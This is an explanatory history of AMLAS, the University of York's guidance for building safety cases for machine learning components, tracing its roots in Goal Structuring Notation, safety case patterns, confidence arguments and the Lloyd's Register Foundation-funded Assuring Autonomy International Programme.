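# The origins of AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning components

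## What AMLAS is and the ideas it rests on

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building a documented argument that a machine learning (ML) component is safe enough for the system it goes into. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli wrote it at the University of York as part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and the first version came out in February 2021. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping the safety assurance, setting the ML safety requirements, managing the data, learning the model, verifying the model and deploying it.

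An ML model is the function that training produces, such as a neural network, and an ML component is that model running on its intended hardware and software. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, uses the example of a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The detector sits between the camera and the software that decides when to brake. If it misses a sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that isn't there, the car may stop for no reason and the driver behind may run into it.

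### Safety cases and the notation for drawing them

The programme's glossary, the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, defines assurance as justified confidence in a property. Here the property is safety, and a safety case is where engineers set out the justification. AMLAS uses a definition that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 2007: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for an argument about any property.)

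A safety case for a factory press needs more than drawings, test results and inspection reports. Someone must also explain which danger each document relates to and why the documents together are enough. The explanation holds only for the stated environment, so a good case for a press in a plant with trained operators does not cover the same press in a school workshop.

Such arguments get long, and in prose it is hard to see which claim depends on which. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s, turns them into diagrams. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six core elements:

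- A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that could be true or false.
- A strategy explains how a group of smaller claims supports a larger one.
- A solution is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context supplies information that the reader needs in order to interpret a claim or strategy, such as a definition or a design document.
- An assumption is a statement on which the argument relies without supporting it.
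- A justification gives the reason for making a claim or adopting a strategy.

The standard develops a fictional press as its running example. Cut down to five elements, the argument goes like this:

1. Goal: the press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant.
2. Strategy: deal with every identified operating hazard in turn.
3. Context for the strategy: the list of identified operating hazards.
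4. Sub-goal: the hazard of operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated.
5. Solution: an inspection report on the press's protective features, including the safety cage around the motor, clutch and belts.

Each element in the list gives a reason to believe the one above it. The fuller version has sub-goals for two other trapping hazards and a second strategy based on compliance with regulations. It also includes a claim that the press will halt safely if someone tampers with the cage, but there is no evidence for that claim yet. A reader could easily miss this gap in a long prose report, but it is easier to see in the diagram, where the claim is a box with nothing beneath it.

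An assumption for this argument might be that the engineers have found every credible hazard. If they haven't, all the sub-goals can be true while the press remains dangerous, which is why GSN gives assumptions their own symbol. A justification might explain why arguing hazard by hazard is sensible for this kind of machine.

SCSC states that GSN records an argument but does not establish its truth. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the weaknesses of current practice as confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. A safety case with any of these weaknesses can still have a tidy GSN diagram.

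### Patterns and confidence arguments

The argument for one press will look much like the argument for another. An argument pattern is a reusable template that keeps the argument's structure and leaves blanks, in curly brackets, for the details. Instantiating the pattern means filling in those blanks for one system and settling whatever else the template leaves open, such as how many hazards need a sub-goal.

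The top claim in the first AMLAS pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the car, Paterson and colleagues fill the blank with "The object detection component". Other blanks take references to documents. For example, the context element for the system description might cite a particular architecture report. The blank for the allocated safety requirements takes the requirements that the car's safety engineers have assigned to the component, expressed without reference to ML technology. One requires the detector to correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres of the car.

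Developers who instantiate a pattern must then find evidence for the claims it contains, and the pattern may not suit their system at all. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing arguments inappropriately can be dangerous. For this reason, under the GSN standard, whoever writes a pattern should record the circumstances in which it applies.

AMLAS depends heavily on two further terms from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. An assurance claim point is a place in a safety argument, marked with a small black square, where a reader could reasonably ask why a particular inference, piece of context or item of evidence deserves trust. The mark refers the reader to a separate confidence argument. This sets out the grounds for believing that the marked item is good enough, the doubts that remain, and why those doubts are too small to matter.

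Suppose a safety argument cites stress tests to show that a part can withstand its operating forces. The tests belong there because they bear directly on whether the part will break. The confidence argument covers whether this type of test is adequate for the claim and whether the testers followed the procedure. Engineers who combine the two arguments tend to get a large, rambling one in which weak spots are hard to find.

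The main argument in AMLAS is that the model satisfies its safety requirements. Separate confidence arguments give the reasons for trusting the training data and the training process. In the argument diagrams, black squares beside the model and the data mark where these confidence arguments attach.

### Learning from labelled examples

AMLAS focuses primarily on off-line supervised learning. "Supervised" means that developers train the model on examples for which they already have the right answers. "Off-line" means that they finish training before the component goes into service. Paterson and colleagues add that they are concerned with traditional models, such as neural networks that classify images, not generative AI such as large language models.

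An example consists of an input *x* and a label *y*. For the sign detector, *x* is a video frame and *y* records where the signs are and what kind they are. A single high-definition colour frame contains more than six million numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and in practice developers shrink or crop it first. A training set of *n* examples is then

*T* = (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ).

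Developers assume that some unknown function *f* links inputs to correct labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*). Nobody can write *f* down, so training searches for a function *h* that comes close to it. The developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the correct labels. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce the loss.

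A model can have a low loss on its training set and still fail on new inputs because it has fitted accidental details of the training examples, a problem called overfitting. Developers want the model to generalise, meaning to perform well on inputs that were not used in training. To estimate how well it does this, they test it on labelled examples held back from training. AMLAS calls for three separate sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for checking it during development, and verification data for a later check. The third set matters because developers who repeatedly use one test set to choose between models end up tuning their choice to that set.

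Even a good test result is a statistical estimate, and it predicts performance on the road only as far as the test frames resemble what the camera will record there. For example, frames shot in sunshine are poor evidence of how well the component will work in fog.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Engineers who write safety-critical software by hand usually follow the V model. They derive safety goals from the hazards, refine the goals into software requirements, turn the requirements into a design, and turn the design into code. They check the result of each step against the step before, then test the software as they assemble it. They can then trace each piece of code back to the hazard it helps to control. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, follows this model and relies on engineers being able to specify completely what each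 component must do.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, took up an earlier objection from Spanfelner and colleagues, who had asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. People learn such categories partly from examples, and rules seem to capture them only in part. That is a reason to use ML, but it also breaks traceability. The stop-sign requirement above fixes how often the detector must succeed and at what distance, but the labelled frames, rather than any document, define which arrangements of pixel values count as a stop sign.

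For safety purposes, a training set is a poor substitute for a specification. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that dangerous situations are often rare, so training sets tend to contain few examples of them. Training also can't serve as verification, because it fits the model to the same examples that a check would use.

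Salay and Czarnecki also tried to measure how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still be usable for machine learning, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a readable implementation but no specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A neural network for perception usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. They give no figure for that combination, but at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods could remain usable. That is a large loss, although these are shares of recommended methods, not of safety, and some of the lost methods may matter much less than others.

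Salay and colleagues note that retraining a model can give a different result even on the same data, and that two models that behave alike may differ greatly internally. An engineer who has assessed one version therefore can't simply reuse parts of that assessment for the next.

Aviation has the same problem. DO-178C, its standard for airborne software, requires engineers to trace requirements to code and code to requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a neural network's source code is in effect the training process and the model's weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also notes that the same input can produce different outputs, but this applies to systems that sample their answers. A fixed sign detector will normally give the same answer for the same frame, yet still lacks a trace between requirements and code. *Artificial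 Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from the engineering standards body SAE, set out concerns that a future aviation standard for AI would have to address. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since adapted the V model into a process it calls learning assurance, and keeps traditional development assurance for the system around the learned part. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, is drafting a dedicated ML standard, ED-324, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

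Data replace the specification only in part, though. Salay and colleagues observe that engineers can still write a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard. Engineers can also specify what the data must contain, check the data against that specification, and impose partial rules, such as that nothing over nine feet tall is a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues take a similar position in AMLAS. They accept that ML developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data and that this vagueness can be appealing, but for rare events such as accidents they consider it a serious problem and insist on concrete safety requirements.

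By 2021 the difficulty was well known, and so were parts of a remedy. Hawkins said in the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) that the York group had not found "a clear and detailed assurance process" that went alongside ML development and produced the evidence for a safety case. The group chose to supply one by building an argument about a single component, stage by stage. It could instead have drawn up a table of recommended techniques, as ISO 26262 does for conventional software, or written one argument that covered the car, the detector, the data and the training together.

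## York's work on safety arguments before machine learning, 1990s to 2013

For AMLAS, the York group could use a method of making safety arguments that York researchers had spent about twenty years developing for conventional systems, at first mainly in military aerospace, defence and air traffic control.

The work began with a practical problem, which Wilson, Kelly and McDermid described in *Safety Case Development* in 1995. Safety cases were growing larger, more complex and more expensive as systems became more integrated and certification standards more stringent. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, also describes a shift in Europe, where regulators relied less on compliance with prescriptive codes and more on developers and operators to make their own case that their systems were safe enough.

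*The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a history that the University of York submitted to a national assessment of research impact, traces the notation to two projects named ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager). The researchers first tried to apply the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who had analysed how everyday arguments connect a claim to its grounds. But industrial users needed a way to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a technique from requirements engineering for splitting a broad goal into narrower ones.

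Early trials of the notation at companies such as Rolls-Royce were promising but inconsistent, because no paper had yet fully defined it. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, which York issued as a report in 1999, defined the notation clearly and set out a step-by-step method for building an argument.

Safety arguments also go out of date. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, point out that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can all challenge an argument while the system is in service. GSN helps because it links each claim to its support, so an engineer can start at the item that changed, follow the links upwards and list the claims that are in doubt.

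### Reusing arguments through patterns

Before safety case patterns existed, engineers reused arguments by copying text from the last project's safety case and changing what seemed to need changing. Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, proposed writing down the reusable parts explicitly as patterns.

In *Safety Case Patterns*, a companion paper from 1998, Kelly and McDermid explain why copying an argument from one safety case to another is risky. The new system may break an assumption that held for the old one. If the copied argument was faulty, nobody can easily find the other safety cases that contain it. Copying also does not record why a good argument worked, so that knowledge can be lost when the engineers who wrote it leave.

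Kelly and McDermid took the remedy from software design, which had taken it from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander had tried to write down what makes buildings and streets pleasant to use. Kelly and McDermid give an example in his style, in which a courtyard works when people have a reason to walk through it, something to look at from the seat and a view out, but is dead space when it has one entrance, three solid walls and no focal point. Software designers recorded their own successful solutions similarly, under fixed headings such as motivation, applicability and consequences. Kelly and McDermid keep those headings for safety arguments. They insist that a diagram alone is not enough, because it doesn't show where the argument would be inappropriate.

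This required new symbols in GSN, so Kelly and McDermid added ones for an element with blanks to fill in, a claim that the author must repeat (once per hazard, for example) and a choice between alternatives.

Their fully documented example concerns the ALARP principle, under which engineers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The top claim is that they have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with the principle. Beneath it are three claims:

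- No intolerable risks are present in the system.
- All tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable.
- The risk from every remaining hazard is negligible.

Each tolerable risk then needs its own argument. The author has to show that the hazard comes with some benefit and can't simply be removed, that measures have reduced the risk, and that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate. For a press that might trap an operator's hand, the author would explain why the moving parts are necessary, cite the guards, and show that any further protection would cost far too much for the safety it added. An intolerable risk that engineers have reduced to a tolerable level still needs the full argument.

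The pattern's text describes pitfalls that the diagram does not show. If the definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible" leave a gap, a hazard can be left out of the argument even though all three branches look complete. Without an agreed point at which to stop reducing risk, engineers may also put very different amounts of effort into risks of the same size.

Kelly's thesis included a catalogue of patterns drawn from existing safety cases. He described it as incomplete, and it did not deal specifically with software. York later developed a software catalogue. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried it out in two real-world case studies, reported in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011). Their criteria included flexibility, whether the patterns exposed gaps in assurance, and whether they kept authors focused on how software contributes to hazards.

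### Safety cases in modules

Patterns made arguments easier to write, but the result was still usually one document about one fixed system, and aircraft makers were moving away from fixed systems. In integrated modular avionics, functions share a set of computers, and engineers can move or replace those functions during the aircraft's life. According to the University of York, QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked in 2000 for an extension of GSN that could handle such systems.

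Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposes dividing the safety case into modules that match the structure of the system as far as possible. Kelly rejects two conventional approaches. Arguing for every possible configuration would be far too expensive for all but the smallest systems. If engineers argued for only one, every later change would need a new safety case, which would waste the system's flexibility.

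Each module needs a stated interface that lists the claims the module supports, the evidence and context it uses, and any claims it leaves for other modules to support. The interface also lists every reference to a claim, piece of evidence or item of context in another named module. Kelly calls a claim supported in another module an "away goal".

In Kelly's small example, the top claim is that a system is acceptably safe, and the strategy is to argue that functions A, B and C are each safe. This works only if the functions are independent, so the argument includes an away goal for independence, which is a claim supported in a separate module. Other modules support the claims about A and B, but the claim about C has no support yet. The interface shows the one claim the module offers, the one still open and the three that depend on other modules.

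Kelly argues that a module's context and evidence should stay visible, however deep in the argument they sit, even though it would be simpler to hide internal details, as programmers often do with software. His reason is that undeclared assumptions can make reuse unsafe, and he cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example.

Engineers who combine two modules first check whether the claims one module needs match the claims the other supports. They then check that the evidence and context are consistent, and that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. They record the agreed relationship in a contract. If someone later rewrites a module, the rest of the safety case can stay unchanged as long as the contract still holds. For the same reason, Kelly advises authors to refer to the property they need, such as the separation of programs in memory, rather than to one supplier's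 way of achieving it.

Kelly admits that the consistency check is easy to state but hard to carry out. For example, one module may contain an analysis of how individual components fail, and another a fault tree for the whole system. Both model the same equipment, and the models may disagree. Sound modules also don't guarantee a safe system. Interactions between parts need their own modules, and engineers can reason about two parts separately only to the extent that the parts are independent. Bate and Kelly (2003) argue that designers must therefore plan for properties such as independence if they want a modular argument later.

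The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a UK programme with Ministry of Defence funding, used the approach and then proposed changes to it. AMLAS similarly separates the claim about the ML component from the wider safety case, which can rely on that claim.

### Separating safety from confidence

An author can divide an argument into modules by subject and still fill one module with every fact that might reassure a reader. Hawkins and colleagues, including John Knight and Patrick Graydon of the University of Virginia, addressed this problem in their 2011 paper.

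Safety evidence is rarely perfect. Software tests may miss part of the safety requirement, the check that decides whether a test has passed may be wrong, or the testers may have run a different version of the program. A careful author responds by adding claims about the testers, their tools and their procedures. Soon the author is including anything that might be relevant to safety, and because almost anything might be, there is no clear point at which to stop.

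Hawkins and colleagues write that people writing safety arguments add material "just in case" and leave out claims that matter, because nobody notices the gaps in so much text. They also say that the link between a claim and the risk it is supposed to address gets lost.

Their remedy is a strict rule that every claim in the safety argument must be about the system or one of its parts, and must have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Claims about the quality of the evidence go into the confidence argument.

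Assurance claim points connect the two arguments. Hawkins and colleagues place them on the links in a GSN diagram because each link represents an assertion, for example that a set of sub-claims, if true, is enough to support the claim above.

The paper's main example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the author supports it with claims about five risks to the patient: hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the materials. The author divides the claim about hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, according to when the pump might deliver too much insulin: during the steady background infusion, during a dose for a meal or a correction, or while someone is priming it.

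The argument also cites the pump's design documentation as context. If the documentation doesn't match the pump, a sound argument may be about the wrong device, so the link to the documentation has an assurance claim point, where a confidence argument addresses whether the document is trustworthy and appropriate. Hawkins and colleagues call a remaining gap in knowledge an assurance deficit. An author can accept a deficit by showing that evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument would be only slightly weaker if the assertion were false, or both.

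One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the design document. The author replies that there are no field reports of such faults, and that testing the finished pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. Another deficit is that a patient might have altered the pump, so that the document no longer describes it. The author replies that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The checks are by far the strongest of these reasons, because a patient who had altered a pump might well not report it.

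In a single argument, the claim about the word processor could appear beside the claim about hypoglycaemia, and a reviewer would have to work out that the first concerns a possible fault in a document and the second a danger to the patient. With two arguments, the reviewer can read about the dangers first and then examine the grounds for trust at each marked link.

The marks can also expose a real safety question by prompting the writer to justify confidence in a definition. The pump argument distinguishes insulin that the patient has commanded from insulin that the patient has not. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and although the two categories seem to cover everything, the definition may not make clear which one includes a dose triggered by an attacker.

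If a deficit is too serious to accept, engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add independent evidence to the safety argument or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues want the effort to reflect the risk, and they don't expect anyone to remove every doubt. In a large safety case, engineers may have to choose which links to examine. They should also look for doubts that several lines of argument share. For example, two sets of test results are less independent than they look if both came from the same faulty simulator.

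The paper offers little evidence that the separation works in practice. Hawkins and colleagues report only that, in their preliminary experience, arguments were clearer and the core safety argument was smaller, and they provide no measurements. They support the separation mainly with the reasoning and the example.

### The software safety principles

An author who separates the arguments knows where a claim belongs, but still has to work out which claims an argument about software needs. This problem matters most when one company supplies the software and another has to argue that the whole system is safe. Hawkins and Kelly (2012) addressed it for defence projects in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, which gives detailed guidance on the information suppliers should provide.

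In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Kelly reduced the task to four principles and a further one that applies to all of them:

1. Engineers must define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
2. They must maintain the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
3. They must show that the software satisfies the requirements.
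4. They must identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. Their confidence in all of this must be in proportion to the software's contribution to system risk.

The last of these is usually written as "+1", and the set is known as the 4+1 principles.

Maintaining the intent of a requirement is difficult. Suppose an insulin pump must never deliver more than 10 units in any hour. A designer turns this into a requirement that one part of the software reject any single request for more than 10 units. A programmer implements the rule correctly, and every test passes. The patient then asks for six units, forgets, and asks for six more twenty minutes later, so the pump delivers 12 units within an hour.

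The software satisfied its detailed requirement, and the engineers could trace that requirement to the original one, but the intent was lost when "in any hour" became "any single request". A better requirement would make the software keep a running total for the past hour. The next level of design could still lose the intent, for instance if the total resets to zero when someone changes the battery. Engineers therefore need to ask at every level whether the new requirements together still prevent the original danger, because a traceability link shows only that two requirements are related.

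The same question arises in AMLAS when developers translate an allocated safety requirement into ML safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues say developers must demonstrate that the two are equivalent. The resemblance weakens after that, because training produces no intermediate designs at which engineers could check the intent again. Kelly had written about neural networks long before AMLAS. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library*, a reading list on safety arguments, includes a 2003 paper by Kurd and Kelly on safety criteria for them.

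### Criticism of safety cases and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, uses the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. People who write one know from the start what it is supposed to conclude. Leveson objects that they will tend to look for evidence that supports the argument and give too little weight to evidence that doesn't. This is confirmation bias, and it can affect honest and competent engineers. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible.

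Charles Haddon-Cave had made a related complaint in the Nimrod Review, his 2009 report on an RAF Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. He warned that the top goal of a GSN argument can lead authors towards a conclusion they have already assumed, and that the safety case then creates over-confidence instead of bringing out uncertainties. He also criticised the bulk of the documents, saying that consultants were producing GSN charts that could be yards long and that making the chart had become an end in itself.

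MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Review for the view that safety cases were a major contributor to the accident and had created a "culture of paper safety". The University of York quotes a more favourable passage from it, in which GSN "provides a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument". Both can be true, since people can misuse a useful notation. Habli and Kelly had warned in 2007 that a GSN diagram only depicts a safety case, comparing it to Magritte's painting of a pipe.

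Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson replies that Leveson gives no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. Wilkinson had helped to develop the British offshore regime, so he was partly defending his own work. His figures are weak evidence for the regime because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after it started, and can't show whether accidents became rarer when it was introduced. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards, but that review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages. He and Leveson agree that rigorous studies are scarce.

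He argues that a capable regulator can counter confirmation bias by challenging each safety case, as he says happens offshore in Britain and Australia. He adds that prescriptive rules also face the difficulty of proving safety, because they imply that companies will be safe if they comply. Both points are reasonable, though the first depends on the regulator having enough time and expertise to find what the authors missed.

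Hawkins and colleagues set out in their February 2011 paper to correct the mixing of two kinds of argument. They remark that the Nimrod Review had highlighted many of the problems with current practice, but they do not present it as their motive. Leveson's paper can't have prompted theirs because it came out that November.

Their method helps with both complaints. It shortens the main argument, and the search for assurance deficits points authors towards places where contrary evidence might exist. But it doesn't remove the bias, because the confidence argument also has a desired conclusion, that there is enough confidence.

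Hawkins addressed the bias directly in 2025, citing Leveson and the Nimrod Review. His method has authors look for ways the system may be unsafe, and he expects this change of process to help more than new notations or tools. Paterson and colleagues give a different reason for using safety cases when they introduce AMLAS. They argue that machine learning has no established safety practice, so developers need to explain to a range of people why what they have done is enough.

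## Lloyd's Register Foundation funding and the Body of Knowledge, 2016 to 2020

York first developed its methods for safety arguments in projects where people wrote the software by hand. The programme that adapted these methods to machine learning got most of its money from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a UK charity founded in 2012 that funds engineering research, education and safety work.

The Foundation owns Lloyd's Register Group, a company with roots in 1760 that checks and advises the operators of ships, energy plants and other high-risk equipment. The University of York (2017) noted when it announced the programme that the company's profits provide part of the Foundation's income. The Foundation therefore had a charitable reason to care about robot safety and also owned a business that sold assurance.

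### What the Foresight Review found

Lloyd's Register Foundation commissions reviews of emerging technologies to help decide where to direct its grants. An earlier review, on big data, had led to £10 million for the Alan Turing Institute, according to Process Industry Informer, a trade publication. The fifth was the *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). David Lane of Heriot-Watt University and four other principal authors wrote it after a two-day workshop in London and an online consultation.

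The review has October 2016 on its cover, and the Foundation's suggested citation is Lane (2016). Some accounts date it to 2018, which can't be right because York referred to the review in November 2017. The error may come from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, a web page on the partnership with York. One sentence there mentions the review and then the year 2018, which could equally refer to the partnership.

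Much of the review is about the benefits of robots. For example, workers at an oil or gas plant must disconnect and vent a pressure vessel before anyone can climb inside to inspect it. A robot could inspect it faster and more often, without putting a person in danger. But if the robot might miss a crack, the plant's owner can't be more confident in the vessel than in the robot. Lane and his co-authors write that robots without adequate assurance of their own become the "limiting assurance factor" for the whole asset.

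They give several reasons why such assurance is hard to get. Engineers can completely describe the space behind barriers where a welding robot works on a production line, but a robot in a street or a collapsed building may meet conditions that nobody listed in advance. Engineers may also struggle to reproduce the known conditions for repeated tests.

Designers also can't count on a person to step in. If a car has been driving itself for some time and runs into fog, the driver may be too slow to take over or may misread the situation. Lane and his co-authors conclude that it may sometimes be better to let the machine go on making decisions, even if some failures result. Safety then depends more on the machine's software.

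The authors thought that suitable methods existed for conventional safety-critical code, and they worried mainly about the cost. But they wrote that assurance approaches for robots that learn "have still to be developed". Certification usually relies on a specification that engineers can test against, and a system that keeps learning in service may learn something that invalidates earlier test results.

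The Lloyd's Register Foundation review mentions one way round the problem, which AMLAS later took. Developers could let the system learn off-line, switch the learning off, run the tests and then leave it off. According to the review, this gives up some of the technology's potential and still leaves the question of how to verify a robot that will face unknown situations.

The review ends with a timeline in which assurance processes for learning systems were expected to emerge in five to ten years, between late 2021 and late 2026. AMLAS came out a few months before that period began, though it covered only the easier, off-line case.

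The review's recommendations fall into four groups: openness and sharing, assurance and certification, security and resilience, and public trust, understanding and skills. Most concern the assurance of autonomous systems, because the authors saw this as "white space" where the Foundation could bring something extra. When York announced the programme, it described assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles the review had identified, which is a stronger claim than the review makes.

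The lists of panel members and workshop participants include nine people from the Foundation and its company. They knew a great deal about certification, so they were likely to notice gaps in it before other gaps. But Salay and his colleagues, who had no connection with the review, found similar gaps in the car industry's safety standard a year later.

### The grant and what it paid for

York and the Foundation announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme on 9 November 2017. The Foundation pledged £10 million and York £2 million, for an initial five years from January 2018. John McDermid, who had worked on safety cases with Kelly since the 1990s, was to lead it. York said that some of the organisations advancing the technology were unfamiliar with established safety engineering, so they needed guidance as well as new research. The review had not stressed this reason for the programme.

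The programme officially launched on 5 July 2018, about six months after work began, according to the University of York's *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme* (2018). It ran longer than first planned. The university's retrospective page, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, gives its dates as 2018 to 2023 and its budget as £12 million. The Foundation's page lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, but those dates include the programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which opened in 2024.

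Kelly's September 2018 slides, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, give the clearest early account of the plan. He calls the programme "a response to the review". York's £2 million was for management and leadership, and other organisations were to carry out significant parts of the work. Kelly explains that York had neither the resources nor the expertise to solve the problems alone, and that robots that cross borders need solutions that more than one country accepts.

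Kelly lists four strands of work: support for demonstrator projects, more fundamental research, education and training, and help for the international community.

A demonstrator was a project built around a real prototype or a system in use, so that researchers had an actual machine to assure. The first five, worth £2.2 million together, covered:

- assistive robots for healthcare, led by Bristol Robotics
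- construction machines that work together, with Volvo Construction Equipment in Sweden as the industrial lead
- robots that work alongside people in flexible manufacturing, led by Machining Centres Europe in Italy
- autonomous management of medication, in the intensive care unit of a hospital in Derby
- autonomous road vehicles, led by the safety consultancy Adelard and involving vehicles in Japan

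That is an average of £440,000 each. At the July launch, McDermid had opened a second call for up to ten more projects, at £100,000 to £500,000 each. By the end there were 26 projects. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* mentions maritime, space and healthcare among their fields.

These projects spanned different industries, which gave York a practical reason to look for methods that didn't depend on one industry's rules. Advice based on ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, would have been of limited use to a hospital in Derby. AMLAS also applies across industries, because developers fill in its argument patterns with their own component and its setting.

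A small group did the research at York, and Kelly's slide of the programme team shows all six people who later wrote AMLAS. His list of research topics differs from the contents of AMLAS. It includes dynamic assurance, which means updating the case for safety while a system is running, and the assurance of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Kelly noted that classical safety processes could not deal with learning in operation, a harder problem that the team also intended to tackle.

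A European training network that York shared with institutions in Germany, France and Belgium came closer. One of its planned junior research positions was on assurance case arguments for machine learning, and another was on moving safety cases from design time to run time. Kelly presents the network as part of the wider "ecosystem" around the programme, so it is little evidence of how the Foundation's money was divided.

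The programme also had fellows, who contributed guidance alongside York staff and the demonstrator projects and later reviewed a draft of AMLAS. Training started with awareness sessions for senior staff and a study of what a master's-level course would need to cover. By York's own final count, the programme trained more than 1,000 people, produced 169 peer-reviewed papers and contributed to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. These figures measure the programme's output, not its effect on robot safety.

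### From a framework to a Body of Knowledge

All four strands contributed to or used one shared resource. The programme at first called it a framework, but had renamed it the Body of Knowledge by June 2018, when McDermid introduced it in a paper. The new name suits what York went on to build, a collection to consult rather than a procedure to follow from start to finish.

McDermid organised the problem around what he called critical barriers to assurance and regulation, and Kelly listed fourteen of them that September. Some concerned people, such as the handover of control between machine and human, the explanations a machine can give, and which risks society will accept. Others concerned the machine, such as how to set bounds on its behaviour and how to monitor it. Still others concerned evidence, including the role of simulation and the investigation of accidents. The barrier closest to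 the subject of AMLAS was "Training and testing AI".

McDermid described what an autonomous system does as a loop of four activities: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the self-driving car, the camera senses light from the road ahead. In the understanding step, the detector uses the image to report a stop sign 60 metres away. Other software decides to slow down, and the brakes act.

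The loop helps engineers locate a fault in a system. If the car runs through a junction, the camera may have been dirty, the detector may have missed the sign, or the planning software may have failed to act on a correct detection. The loop also shows where developers are likely to use machine learning. Kelly's slides describe understanding and deciding as heavily dependent on AI.

McDermid stated that the Body of Knowledge was not a safety case. Developers could use it to learn what a safety case should cover, but they still had to write one. This limit was intended from the start, and AMLAS later covered some of the work left to developers.

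The programme's annual report for 2018 set out the structure. It had four areas, and each consisted of assurance objectives, which are things that a developer needs to establish. The University of York's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020) describes the areas as follows:

1. Defining the behaviour that the system must have.
2. Implementing a system that provides this behaviour.
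3. Understanding and controlling deviations from it.
4. Gaining approval to operate the system.

For the car, a developer would begin by describing which roads it should drive on and how it should behave at junctions. The second area would cover the camera, the detector and the rest of the design, and the third would cover what happens when, for example, the detector reports a sign that isn't there. The fourth would cover the rules the car must meet before anyone can use it on a public road.

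The first three areas have much in common with the 4+1 principles from 2013, which also run from safety requirements, through implementation, to hazardous behaviour. But the Body of Knowledge covers the whole machine, its surroundings and the regulator, whereas the principles were about software.

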